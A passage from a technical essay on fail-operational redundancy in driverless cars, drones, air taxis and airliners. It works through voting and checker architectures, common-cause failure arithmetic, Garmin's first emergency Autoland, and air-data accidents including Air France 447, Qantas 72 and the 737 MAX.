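The real AESOP drone flew at less than 1 m/s, and an external motion-capture system supplied its position. It landed on a second box when another drone occupied the first, moved to a holding zone when both were occupied, and correctly ignored a keyboard on the ground. The FORTRESS drone also relied on motion capture. These flights show that the software runs on real hardware, but motion capture removed one of the main difficulties, since a car in smoke may have unreliable estimates of both its own position and its surroundings.

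Speed makes the method even harder to transfer from drones to cars. A drone at 1 m/s covers 4.3 metres while it waits 4.3 seconds for an answer, whereas a car at 30 m/s covers 129 metres. Traffic can also close an escape route during the wait, and neither drone had to deal with vehicles behind it. Planning with a reserved escape looks most promising for cars where the fallback is a stop in lane, because that needs little perception and the planner can keep it available almost everywhere. A language model could then reduce the harm of that stop by choosing among better stopping places, but the car's safety shouldn't depend on the answer.

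## Systems that cannot simply stop

Stopping in lane requires little perception, but it requires working brakes and power. If a car's only computer fails at 30 m/s, nothing can carry out the stop. The same problem applies to an aircraft until it lands and to a walking robot while it is upright. Such machines have to be fail-operational, meaning they keep working after a failure, at least until they reach a safe state.

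A car needs redundant steering, braking, sensors and control software once no driver is supervising it, according to *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (Schmid, Fritzsch and colleagues, 2021).

### From one channel to four

A channel is a complete chain from input to command, such as a sensor, a computer and a power supply. For illustration, suppose each channel fails at a rate of $\lambda = 10^{-5}$ per hour, or once in 100,000 hours. If a machine has only one channel, a fault can send a wrong command straight to the steering.

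A machine with two channels can compare their outputs. If they differ by more than a set tolerance, at least one is wrong, but the comparison can't show which, so the machine has to shut both down. This works for a factory arm, but a car on a bend would lose its steering.

Comparing two channels also misses errors that both share. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2018), the vocabulary of ISO 26262, gives the example of a system that compares readings from two temperature sensors. If they differ by 5°C or more, the system treats the difference as a fault and switches to a safe state. If both sensors drift together and stay within 5°C of each other, the system detects no fault.

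Three channels can vote, so two healthy ones overrule a faulty one and the machine keeps running. Four channels arranged as two self-checking pairs also keep it running. Each pair compares its own outputs and switches itself off if they differ, and the other pair takes over.

The table shows how often each design loses its function if failures are independent and the machine needs one minute ($\tau$ = 1/60 hour) to reach a safe state after the first failure.

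| Design | After one channel fails | Rate of losing the function |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | May send wrong commands | $\lambda$ = 10⁻⁵ per hour |
| Compared pair | Shuts down | $2\lambda$ = 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour |
| Three voting channels | Continues on the majority | $6\lambda^2\tau$ = 1 × 10⁻¹¹ per hour |
| Two self-checking pairs | Continues on the healthy pair | $8\lambda^2\tau$ = 1.3 × 10⁻¹¹ per hour |

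Voting among three channels improves reliability only on short missions or with regular repairs. Without repairs, the channels lose their majority after 83,000 hours on average ($5/(6\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the failure rate of each channel), while a single channel lasts 100,000 hours on average. But on a ten-hour flight that starts with all three working, the probability of losing the majority is about 3 in 100 million, compared with a 1 in 10,000 probability that a single channel fails.

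Voting is harder when the channels plan a car's path. One may steer left around an obstacle and another right, and both may be correct, but a car that followed the average of their paths would hit the obstacle. Giving the channels different software, so that they don't share bugs, makes such disagreements more frequent.

### Emergency operation

ISO 26262 uses the term "emergency operation" for running on whatever still works after a fault until the system reaches a safe state. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* (2018) includes guidelines on the two time limits that apply.

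The fault-tolerant time interval is the time from a fault to a possible hazard if nothing reacts. A car that loses its steering at 30 m/s on the motorway curve described earlier crosses the lane marking after about 1.4 seconds. The backup steering has to detect the fault, take over and correct the course within that time.

The other limit is how long the machine may run on the remaining equipment before the risk becomes unreasonable. With one channel left, the probability of losing it is about 1.7 in 10 million during a one-minute stop and 50 in 10 million during a half-hour drive to the depot. A designer can accept the longer drive only with better evidence that the remaining channel is reliable.

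Suppose a driverless car has two channels, each of which reliably detects its own faults. Either can fail first, at a combined rate of $2\lambda$, and the other must then fail within the minute that the car needs to stop:

$$2\lambda^2\tau = 2 \times (10^{-5})^2 \times \tfrac{1}{60} \approx 3 \times 10^{-12} \text{ per hour}.$$

Now suppose that 2% of failures are common-cause and disable both channels. Writing $\beta$ for this share, the car loses both channels at once at a rate of

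$$\beta\lambda = 0.02 \times 10^{-5} = 2 \times 10^{-7} \text{ per hour}.$$

This is about 60,000 times the rate of independent double failures. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would have a common-cause loss about every 500 days and an independent double failure about once every 80,000 years. The argument that a system is safe because its components are duplicated therefore depends mostly on $\beta$, which engineers can rarely measure.

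The calculation also assumes that the backup works when the car needs it. If the operator can discover a failed backup only by testing it every 100 hours, a failure goes undetected for 50 hours on average. The car then loses both channels at a rate of about 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, 1,500 times the rate for independent failures within the minute. *Safety First for Automated Driving* (Wood, Robbel and colleagues, 2019), a joint paper by eleven companies, therefore lists a separate capability for detecting that degraded operation is unavailable.

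### Why fog counts as a common cause

ISO's definition of a common-cause failure covers failures caused by events outside the equipment. Fog nearly fits this definition because it can blind every camera on a car at once. The cameras haven't strictly failed, so the problem falls under ISO 21448, but the car still loses both channels.

Fog is also far more frequent than hardware faults. If a car meets fog thick enough to make its cameras unusable once in 1,000 hours, that is 5,000 times the common-cause rate in the example. A second identical camera with its own computer and power supply protects against a broken camera but not fog.

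When a scene has been manipulated, voting between sensor channels may confirm the error. Suppose two camera channels and a radar channel vote on whether the road is clear, and the lorry ahead has a picture of an open road on its rear doors. The radar detects the lorry, but the two cameras outvote it. An attacker can also search for a scene that fools every channel, so a failure rate per hour is a poor measure of the risk.

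Using different sensors in each channel reduces the overlap in their failures, since radar works in most fog. Each channel can also check the other's planned path against its own model of the surroundings, which may reveal a misperception that no hardware check would catch. This doesn't help if both models are wrong in the same way.

### Backup hardware in a driverless car

The backup system only has to bring the car to a safe stop, so it can be simpler than the main system. It needs a computer that can take over at once, a second way to brake and steer, and a power supply that keeps working if the main one fails. If both computers depend on one fuse, a blown fuse will disable both.

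The size of the backup depends on how far the car has to go. If the backup computer, its sensors, and the steering and brakes draw 1.5 kilowatts, one minute of emergency operation takes 25 watt-hours, which a small battery can supply, while half an hour takes 750 watt-hours.

The reduced sensor set only has to be good enough for the stop. If the backup is a single forward sensor that reliably detects obstacles at 60 metres, the highest safe speed is 20 m/s, assuming as before a half-second delay and braking at 4 m/s². A car that loses its main sensors at 30 m/s needs 2.5 seconds and about 62 metres to slow to that speed, and until then it is moving too fast to stop within the distance it can see. The designer can accept this brief risk or pay for a longer-range sensor. With this backup, the car can stop in its lane but cannot move to the shoulder.

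Waymo's own safety reports describe backup computing, braking, steering and power. They show which functions the company duplicates, but they don't give the share of failures in which a single cause would disable both a system and its backup, and the protection depends mostly on that share.

*E/E Architectures on the Way to Level 4*, from the supplier TrustMotion, claims that a Level 4 system should fail no more than about 10⁻⁸ times per hour, or once in roughly ten thousand years of operation. At that rate, a fleet of 3,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would average one failure about every nine years. In the example, the common-cause share would have to fall from 2% to 0.1% to meet this target. Demonstrating it by test driving alone would take about 300 million hours without a failure.

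According to AEEmobility's *New safety architecture for autonomous driving*, Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology, wants the average time between system failures to be at least as long as it is for human drivers. The company also wants makers to disclose which risks they consider reasonable. How strict the failure target is depends on which human failures count, since drivers have minor collisions far more often than fatal ones.

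### Voting or checking?

In a late 2023 report, The Autonomous, an industry group that the supplier TTTech Auto started in 2019, compared published architectures for automated driving. Fraunhofer's *Architectures for Safe Automated Driving* (2024) summarises the report. The group assessed the designs on availability, reliability, scalability, simplicity, cybersecurity and safety when nothing is broken. It found that the most suitable designs were those in which a "doer" drives, a "checker" evaluates the doer's plans, and a "fallback" stops the car if the checker rejects them.

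This arrangement tolerates any single error. If the doer plans a dangerous path, the checker rejects it. If the checker wrongly rejects a good path, the fallback makes an unnecessary but controlled stop. An accident requires two errors at once, such as the doer planning a dangerous path and the checker accepting it. Unlike voting channels, the three parts don't have to produce similar outputs. Designers can also divide a strict safety requirement among the parts, so that each can be developed less rigorously. ISO 26262 allows this only if the parts are sufficiently independent, and Fraunhofer's summary calls this independence a key challenge.

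*Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems* (Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues, 2026) models four of the group's designs for a Level 4 car on a highway. It assumes that complex parts fail at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour and simple ones, such as voters, at 10⁻⁶. If no part can supply a trustworthy command, the car carries out a stored manoeuvre, such as a controlled deceleration. This manoeuvre succeeds 85% of the time in the main comparison.

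| Design | Response to failures | Safety over 35,000 hours | Time in operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three voting channels that rarely disagree | Outvotes a faulty channel and drives on | High at first, then declines | Longest |
| Three voting channels that often disagree | Often stops although nothing has failed | Lowest | Shortest |
| One checker for both doer and fallback | Stops after any single failure | Second highest, fairly steady | Fairly short |
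| Separate checkers for doer and fallback | Can drive on if only the fallback side fails | Highest, but declines | Medium |
| AD-EYE: a supervisor limits the doer, and nothing checks the fallback | Usually stops, but may miss a faulty fallback | Middling | Fairly short |

If a car keeps driving after one failure, a second has time to occur. Drago and colleagues found that, if every car runs until it stops for good, AD-EYE is the most likely to end in a safe state and the design with separate checkers is much less likely to. This ranking matters less for a real fleet, because the model includes no repairs and 35,000 hours is almost ten years of driving at ten hours a day. An operator who takes a car out of service after its first fault avoids most of the later decline.

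The model is less informative about common causes. Drago and colleagues varied the share of failures due to common causes from 5% to 20% and found almost no change in how often cars eventually ended up unsafe. A larger share even lengthened the average time to failure. This happens because the model keeps each part's total failure rate fixed, so more shared failures mean fewer separate ones. Common causes still account for nearly all the risk during a one-minute stop, so these results don't show that they are harmless there.

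Drago and colleagues describe their results as indicative because they did not check them against real systems. They took their parameter values from preliminary estimates and guidelines agreed with the group. Two of the five authors work at TTTech Auto. The ranking of designs is therefore best read as a consequence of each design's rules. The disagreement result is probably the most useful for designers considering a vote among neural networks.

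### Aircraft that have to land first

An aircraft's emergency operation lasts until it has landed, perhaps half an hour. With that duration, the independent double-failure rate in the two-channel example rises to 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, still far below the common-cause rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷. Airliners vote on airspeed readings, but a common cause such as ice can block several of the probes at once.

Electric air taxis that take off vertically have little or no ability to glide when hovering. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore requires "continued safe flight and landing" from those that carry paying passengers or fly over congested areas. After a failure, the aircraft must remain controllable and be able to land at a vertiport, using emergency procedures if necessary, without requiring exceptional skill from the pilot. Other small vertical take-off aircraft only need to be capable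 of a controlled emergency landing. In the stricter category, EASA limits catastrophic failures to 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Two channels with a 2% common-cause share would exceed that limit by a factor of 200.

Meeting the requirement adds weight. If one rotor fails on an aircraft that hovers on eight, and the opposite rotor has to throttle back to keep the aircraft level, the remaining six must each produce a third more thrust. The power needed to hover rises with thrust to the power of 1.5, so each remaining motor must deliver 54% more power than in a normal hover. The batteries must supply 15% more power in total until the aircraft reaches a landing place. If all the batteries are in one compartment, a fire can remove the benefit of the extra motors.

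*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) notes that the aviation literature contains relatively little guidance on how a system's architecture affects how easy it is to show that the system is safe.

### The first emergency use of Autoland

Emergency autoland is a fallback for when the pilot of a small aircraft can no longer fly it. Because braking alone is not enough, the system chooses an airport with a suitable runway and weather, flies there clear of terrain, warns air traffic control, descends, flies the approach, lands and stops on the runway.

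Garmin's Autoland first landed an aircraft in an emergency on 20 December 2025. The aircraft was a twin-engine Beechcraft King Air B200 built in 1984, and Blackhawk Aerospace had installed the system that February, according to King Air Magazine. The plane left Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers, then suffered a rapid, uncommanded loss of cabin pressure, McMillin reports in *Super King Air 200 Deploys Garmin Autoland During Depressurization*. The Federal Aviation Administration said the pilot lost communication with air traffic control and an "onboard emergency autoland system was ...", according to ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system* (2025). The aircraft landed safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver.

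Buffalo River Aviation, the operator, said the pilots remained conscious and capable when Garmin Autoland landed their King Air B200 (Aviation A2Z, *Garmin Autoland Lands Plane But Pilots Were Not Incapacitated*, 2025), although early reports had suggested they were incapacitated. They put on oxygen masks and decided to leave Autoland engaged (heise online, *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time*). The next day, the aircraft flew to Oklahoma City at 11,000 feet (Thurber, *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation*, 2025), which is low enough to fly without cabin pressure.

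AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes* reports that Garmin confirmed this was the first use of Autoland outside tests and demonstrations. At the time, the NTSB was still deciding whether the event met its criteria for an investigation, so the details of what happened on board come mainly from the operator.

The landing is good evidence that a fallback can fly a whole approach in service, even in a 41-year-old aircraft with retrofitted equipment. It is weaker evidence for the most important case, where no pilot can intervene, because two capable pilots were watching and could have done so. Reacting to the loss of pressure was still sensible, because pilots without oxygen can soon become too confused to notice that they need help. Autoland takes over only the pilot's job and still needs working engines, flight controls and navigation, so it cannot remedy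 a failure in those.

### What another channel buys

Redundant equipment costs money, adds weight, uses more power, and needs a component to choose between the channels. Designers can save parts by duplicating only some of the equipment, but *Experiences from Large-Scale Model Checking* (2020) points out that they then need arbitration logic to switch between several fallback modes. That logic can also fail. A single switch with a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour would disable the two-channel car five times as often as common-cause failures do, so all four designs in Drago and colleagues' model have two voters or selectors.

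Adding identical channels beyond the second reduces the loss rate very little. In the example, eliminating independent double failures would reduce the total loss rate by 3 × 10⁻¹² per hour, while halving the common-cause share would reduce it by 10⁻⁷, about 30,000 times as much. A carmaker that can afford one more component should therefore usually choose a different kind of sensor or a separate power supply over a third identical computer.

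Building a backup that differs from the main system takes extra work, because engineers have to develop, test and maintain two designs. Even then, separate teams often make mistakes on the same hard cases. For a car that can stop within a minute, a simple, dissimilar backup seems worth the extra work, but a second complete driving system is harder to justify. Designers of air taxis have less choice, because the backup must keep the aircraft flying to a landing place, and each kilogram of spare equipment reduces passenger capacity or range.

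## Autopilot disconnection and flight control laws in airliners

Unlike Garmin's Autoland, which takes control from the pilots in an emergency, an airliner's autopilot usually disconnects and returns control to the pilots when the flight computers detect unreliable data. The pilots then often fly with less help from the computers than usual.

### What air data measures

Pilots and flight computers need to know how fast the aircraft is moving through the air, how high it is and at what angle its wings meet the airflow (the angle of attack). Engineers call these measurements air data. A forward-facing pitot tube collects the total pressure $p_t$ of the oncoming air, and small openings in the fuselage sense the static pressure $p_s$ of the surrounding air. Static pressure falls with height, so it gives the altitude. The difference between the two pressures gives the airspeed. For air of density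 $\rho$,

$$v = \sqrt{\frac{2(p_t-p_s)}{\rho}},$$

with a correction at jet speeds because the air compresses. Small vanes on the fuselage turn with the airflow and measure the angle of attack. If that angle gets too large, the wing stalls, meaning that it loses much of its lift.

If ice blocks the front of a pitot tube but not its drain hole, the pressure inside falls towards the static pressure, and the indicated speed drops sharply although the aircraft has not slowed down. On Air France flight 447, one indicated speed fell from about 275 knots (509 km/h) to 60 knots. Because the difference between the two pressures varies with the square of the speed, the measured difference was then only about 5% of the true one.

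### Comparing three sources

Airbus airliners have three air data units, each with its own probes. The flight control computers compare the units' readings and often use the middle one, a form of the voting described earlier. If the units read 275, 273 and 180 knots for long enough, the computers reject the third and continue with the other two. If those two later read 273 and 120 knots, neither is safe to use for control.

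Designers have to choose how large a disagreement between sensors must be, and how long it must last, before the system rejects a sensor. Looser limits avoid rejecting working sensors in turbulence but let false data through for longer. No choice of limits helps if several sensors are wrong in the same way.

### From normal law to direct law

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's sidestick sends requests to computers, which move the control surfaces. The flight control law is the rule that converts a request into a movement. According to AirlineGeeks' *A320’s Sudden Descent Linked to Faulty Computer* (2025), the A320 has two elevator aileron computers (ELACs), three spoiler elevator computers and two flight augmentation computers, and the system redistributes their work if one fails. The law in force depends on which computers and data are still usable.

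| Law | Response to the sidestick | Protections | What the crew sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | The computers hold the flight path and adjust the trim | Limits on load factor, pitch, bank, angle of attack and excessive speed | Green marks at the pitch and bank limits |
| Alternate | Pitch control stays similar, but roll control may become direct | The load factor limit remains. The pitch and bank limits go. Weaker aids replace the angle-of-attack and speed limits, or nothing does if airspeed is lost | Amber crosses instead of green marks, and an alternate law warning |
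| Direct | The stick moves the surfaces directly, and the pilot trims by hand | None, though stall and overspeed warnings remain | A direct law warning and an amber reminder to trim manually |

In normal law, a pilot who pulls the stick fully back gets a steep climb or a tight turn but should not be able to stall the aircraft, whereas in direct law the same movement can stall it within seconds. The details vary by aircraft model and failure.

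Losing airspeed data disconnects the autopilot, which sets off an alarm and a red warning light. The flight directors, bars on the display that guide the pilots to the right attitude, may disappear. The autothrust stops adjusting the engines.

AeroInside's *British Airways A321 at Edinburgh on Jun 16th 2012, unreliable airspeeds* describes a flight on which the autopilot disconnected and the crew switched off the autothrust and flight directors, as their checklist required. The airspeed soon appeared normal again, but the aircraft stayed in alternate law and would revert to direct law for landing. The crew diverted to Stansted because its winds were more favourable than Heathrow's. Engineers later found all the air data and flight control systems working normally.

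Because of the latching described earlier, a passing disturbance left the crew with a degraded aircraft for the rest of the flight. Latching is a reasonable precaution, since a frozen probe that thaws once may freeze again, but the crew has to land without protections that might have worked. In a similar event two months earlier, another British Airways A321 crew recognised that abnormal angle-of-attack readings might cause false stall warnings, and landed safely in direct law. AeroInside's *British Airways A321 at London on Apr 20th 2012, unreliable airspeeds* reports that investigators found the April conditions were within the icing certification standards, while those in June were outside them.

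### Air France 447: a correct rejection and a surprised crew

*Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by France's air accident investigation authority, the BEA, examines the loss of Flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. Over the Atlantic, ice crystals obstructed the pitot tubes. The flight control system rejected the air data, disengaged the autopilot and autothrust, and reverted to a flight control law with fewer protections. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the system responded as designed.

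The captain was resting, and two copilots were at the controls. The pilot flying moved the stick rapidly from side to side, almost to its stops, and pulled the nose up to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The BEA, quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, attributed the size of these inputs to startle and "emotional shock at the autopilot disconnection". The other pilot noticed the loss of airspeed indications and the change of flight control law, but neither pilot called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure.

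The aircraft climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet. A rough energy calculation shows why this was dangerous. At a true airspeed of about 240 m/s, and ignoring thrust and drag, a climb of $h$ = 914 metres reduces the speed to

$$\sqrt{v^2-2gh} = \sqrt{240^2 - 2 \times 9.8 \times 914} \approx 199 \text{ m/s}.$$

The air at 38,000 feet is also about 13% thinner. Lift depends on air density and the square of the speed, so the wing needed a lift coefficient about two-thirds higher to support the same weight. It had little margin for that increase, and the aircraft stalled. In normal law, the angle-of-attack protection would have opposed the nose-up input.

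The stall warning sounded for almost a minute, then stopped because the computers treated angle-of-attack readings as invalid when the measured speed was below 60 knots. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct action, the speed rose and the warning returned. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

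Valid airspeeds had returned within about a minute, but alternate law remained in force for the rest of the flight. Rejecting the bad speeds was right, since an autopilot that acted on a reading of 60 knots might have dived to regain speed. The design left the response to two pilots, who had to understand the failure, the new control law and the aircraft's attitude at night, with little preparation for flying by hand at that altitude.

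### Qantas 72: false data that passed the filter

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of its three air data units began to transmit brief false values, or spikes. Two minutes later, the aircraft's computers pitched it down in response to spikes in the angle-of-attack data, according to *In-flight upset* (2011), a report by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB). The faulty unit did not flag its data as invalid. The other two units continued to work correctly, the ATSB reported during its investigation.

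The computers normally averaged the angle of attack from two of the three units. If one value jumped away from the median of all three, they kept using the last good average for 1.2 seconds. But a second spike arriving just as that period ended could enter the average. If the true angle was 2 degrees and the spike was 50, for example, the average would be 26 degrees, far beyond the angle at which a wing stalls, and the protection would push the nose down.

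The first pitch-down command lasted less than two seconds but threw almost all the unrestrained occupants to the ceiling, FlightGlobal reported. A milder one followed nearly three minutes later. At least 110 of the 303 passengers were injured. The crew could not prevent the first pitch-down because the computer had reacted before anyone could recognise its response as false.

flyingpenguin's *Final ATSB Report on 2008 Qantas flight QF72* quotes the finding that this was the only known upset of its kind in over 28 million flight hours. That is about $3.6 \times 10^{-8}$ per hour, so ordinary flight testing would almost certainly never have found the flaw. Two other occurrences involved similar behaviour by an air data unit without an upset, because the effect depended on the timing of the spikes.

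Airbus redesigned the algorithm so that incorrect data from any single unit would not affect it, according to ATSB (2011). The repair didn't depend on knowing what triggered the spikes, which investigators never established. They considered interference from a nearby naval radio station unlikely, as Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive* reports.

### XL Airways 888T: two frozen sensors against one

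Seven weeks later, an A320 crashed into the sea near Perpignan, killing all seven people on board. The flight, covered in BEA's *Accident on 27 November 2008 off the coast of Canet-Plage* (2010), was meant to check the aircraft's systems before XL Airways Germany returned it to Air New Zealand. Workers had rinsed the aircraft without properly shielding the angle-of-attack sensors. Water entered at least two of the three and later froze, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

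The BEA reports that sensors 1 and 2 stopped moving at 32,000 feet. In cruise, their readings matched each other and roughly matched the third sensor's, so comparing the three revealed no fault. When the aircraft later slowed, the third sensor's reading correctly rose, and the voting logic treated that sensor as the faulty one. If the first two had frozen at 4 degrees, for example, the middle of the three values would have stayed at 4 while the working sensor rose to 12.

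The crew slowed the aircraft at low altitude because they expected the angle-of-attack protection to intervene. They were demonstrating the protections rather than checking them, according to *Hands across the sea* (2011), a conference paper about the investigation. The computers were using the frozen readings, so the protection did not intervene.

As the aircraft slowed, the automatic trim had moved the horizontal stabiliser towards nose-up. When the stall warning sounded, the crew applied full thrust. The controls reverted to direct law, in which the automatic trim no longer worked, and nobody trimmed by hand, so the stabiliser stayed nose-up while the crew dealt with the stall. Thrust from the engines, which hang below the wings, also pushed the nose up.

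The same rinse had wetted both sensors, so this was a common-cause failure, and no choice of tolerance would have fixed it. The crew had no reason to suspect the sensors. A low-speed test of the protection needs enough height to recover if the protection fails.

The same weakness reappeared in November 2014 on a Lufthansa A321 climbing out of Bilbao. Two vanes froze, and the protection pushed the nose down until the aircraft had lost about 4,000 feet. The crew eventually switched off air data equipment on purpose to force the aircraft into alternate law, a degraded law that was safer in this case.

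### Boeing 737 MAX: no comparison at all

The 737 MAX has conventional controls, not an Airbus-style fly-by-wire system. Boeing added the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) because the MAX's larger engines, mounted further forward, changed how the aircraft handled at high angles of attack. MCAS moved the stabiliser to push the nose down. It operated with the flaps up and the autopilot off.

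The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight. On Lion Air flight 610, on 29 October 2018, the left sensor read about 21 degrees too high, probably because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Each activation could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees over about ten seconds, and it could activate again five seconds after the pilots stopped trimming the other way. The captain countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

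On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 gave an extreme reading shortly after take-off, and MCAS pushed that aircraft down too. The crash killed all 157 people on board. Ethiopian and American investigators disagreed about why the sensor failed, and the Americans suspected a bird strike. Comparing the two sensors would have exposed the problem, whatever the cause.

In both flights, the nose-down trim was accompanied by false stall warnings and conflicting speed and altitude readings. Boeing's safety analysis had assumed that pilots would recognise and counter unwanted trim within a few seconds. That assumption may be realistic for a single fault in a simulator session, but it is much less realistic when one sensor sets off several alarms at once.

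The revised MCAS compares readings from both angle-of-attack sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees with the flaps up, the software disables MCAS for the rest of the flight. When the sensors agree, MCAS can activate only once per high-angle event, and its nose-down command is limited to what the pilots can counter by pulling on the control column.

The two sensors now work like the compared pair described earlier, which shuts down when the two disagree. This is acceptable because pilots can fly the MAX without MCAS.

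### Procedures, training and backup displays

Pilots can fly safely for a while without an airspeed reading because an aircraft of known weight settles at a predictable speed for a given pitch attitude and thrust. Under the unreliable-airspeed procedure, the crew switches off the autopilot, autothrust and flight directors, sets a known pitch and thrust, and then uses tables to fly level while looking for the faulty source. On an A320 above 10,000 feet, if the flight path is unsafe, the initial setting is 5 degrees nose-up with climb thrust. The crew of flight 447 raised the nose to more than twice that angle.

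After the accident, airlines replaced the type of pitot tube involved and paid more attention to manual flying at high altitude. Manufacturers and regulators also changed the standard stall recovery. Crews now lower the nose first, even at the cost of height, whereas earlier training often emphasised full thrust and minimal loss of altitude. US airlines have had to give pilots training in stalls and upsets since March 2019, and European rules followed later that year. (Flight 447 was not the only reason, since a turboprop had stalled and crashed near Buffalo, New York, a few months before it.)

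Airbus's backup speed scale replaces the normal speed display after the crew has turned off all three air data units. It uses the angle of attack to show whether the aircraft is flying too slowly, too fast or within a safe green band. The original version was suitable only below about 25,000 feet, so it would not have helped the crew of flight 447 when the speed readings first failed.

A synthetic airspeed is a number that the computers calculate from other measurements when the pitot tubes are in doubt. In steady, level flight, lift equals weight $W$. If $S$ is the wing area and $C_L(\alpha)$ the lift coefficient at angle of attack $\alpha$, then

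$$v = \sqrt{\frac{2W}{\rho S\,C_L(\alpha)}}.$$

The aircraft's weight is known from its loading and fuel consumption. At small angles of attack, the lift coefficient is roughly proportional to the difference between the angle of attack and the angle at which the wing produces no lift. If that difference is 5 degrees in cruise, a vane that reads one degree too high makes the calculated speed about 9% too low, or 251 knots instead of 275. On approach, with a difference of 10 degrees, the same error makes the calculated speed less than 5% too low. The method is therefore less accurate in cruise at high altitude, where the range of safe speeds is also narrow.

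Another substitute uses inertial sensors, which measure how the aircraft moves over the ground. The computers can estimate airspeed by subtracting the last reliable wind estimate from the ground velocity. If the wind then changes by 10 knots along the flight path, the airspeed estimate is wrong by 10 knots. The method is therefore useful for an interruption of a minute but not for an hour over the ocean. Satellite navigation can correct inertial drift over longer periods but is vulnerable to interference.

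Boeing's 787 can display a speed based on the angle of attack if its normal airspeed readings fail. A US law of December 2022 requires the 737 MAX to have a third, calculated source of angle of attack and a way to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. The calculated source would let the aircraft identify which vane is faulty, not just detect that the two disagree, provided its inputs don't depend on that vane. The deadline for existing aircraft depends on when regulators certify the MAX 10.

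### The A320 action of November 2025

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down at 35,000 feet in smooth air. It lost about 100 feet, and 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, according to the NTSB text reproduced by NTSB Reports (2025), an independent website. The pitch-down lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, and probably happened during a switch from one elevator aileron computer (ELAC) to another, according to preliminary data in BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*.

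The aircraft probably accelerated downward much more sharply in the first moments than its loss of height suggests. At a steady acceleration, descending 100 feet in 4.5 seconds would have required about 3 m/s², less than a third of gravity, which would not have lifted people out of their seats.

JetBlue identified ELAC 2 as faulty and replaced it. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* reports that on 28 November, Airbus told operators that ELAC B hardware with software version L104 was vulnerable to solar flares. In the worst case, an uncommanded elevator movement could overload the aircraft's structure. AeroMorning's *Why Has the ELAC L104 Alert Turned into a Global Recall?* reports that the authorities required airlines to act on over 6,000 aircraft before their next flight.

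The remedy was to go back to the previous software, L103+. American Airlines initially identified about 340 of its roughly 480 A320-family aircraft as affected and expected the work to take about two hours on many of them (Castanet's *Airlines adopt software fix for Airbus A320*). Airlines could move an unmodified aircraft to a workshop, but only without passengers and in at most three flights.

High-energy particles can flip a bit in a computer's memory or processor, which can turn the number 5 into 4,101, for example. In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026), a safety engineer explains that airliners rely mainly on redundant channels that outvote the corrupted one. Error-correcting memory also helps, but it doesn't protect data inside the processor. When he worked on the landing gear software for the A380, his team kept three copies of critical data, one with every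 bit inverted, so the software could detect and restore a corrupted copy.

Daniels suspects that L104 added a function that the other channels did not cross-check and that lacked enough software protection. He calls this a guess, but it is plausible because going back to the old software satisfied the authorities. However, going back would also remove other kinds of software defect.

Investigators have confirmed less about the cause than headlines about solar radiation suggested. The NTSB describes a concern with the ELAC's software design as a possible contributing factor. Its investigators examined the ELACs at Thales, the French manufacturer, and sent other components to their manufacturers. German investigators later joined, with the equipment maker Northrop Grumman LITEF as adviser, which suggests that the inquiry extends beyond the ELACs. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive AD No.: 2026-0134*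 (2026), issued on 8 July, still describes the ELAC malfunction as a possible factor and permits approved ELACs other than those with L103+.

The autopilot stayed engaged throughout and stopped the descent. Unlike in the Air France case, the air data was apparently still usable and the problem was in the equipment that carried out the commands. Disconnecting the autopilot would have removed a correction that was working.

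### Hand over, or fly on substitute data?

One argument for handing control to the pilots is that they have information a rejected data source lacks. They can compare pitch, thrust, weather and recent events, and decide that a stall warning is false. The two British Airways crews in 2012 did this well. Before flight 447, other A330 and A340 crews had also lost their airspeed readings in cruise and kept control. Accident records overrepresent crews who failed, because there is little record of those who succeeded.

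Substitute data can fail for the same reason as the original. Icing may affect both pitot tubes and vanes, and on a flight like 888T, where two vanes froze, a synthetic airspeed based on them would be wrong. An autopilot that kept flying on it could hide the problem until the aircraft had little speed left. Pilots who take over after several minutes of this are worse off than those who take over at once.

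The argument for keeping more automation is that a sudden handover gives the crew control when they understand the situation least. Many airspeed failures at cruising altitude last less than a minute, so an automatic response needs to keep the aircraft steady only for that long. Flight 447 was flying stably until its airspeed readings failed. If its pitch had then stayed 2 degrees too low, it would have descended roughly 1,650 feet in a minute, which a crew could easily correct.

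That is a reason to add a fallback mode simpler than the full autopilot. Using inertial sensors but no airspeed data, it could hold the average pitch and thrust of the previous minute, keep the wings level and warn the crew clearly that the airspeed is invalid. It would use an average because turbulence may have disturbed the pitch just before the failure. The mode would be unsafe for long periods or during large changes of altitude, so the crew would still have to take over within a few minutes. In cruise, it seems a better first reaction than an immediate handover, although it would need testing against faults in the inertial data and against crews who wait too long to take over.

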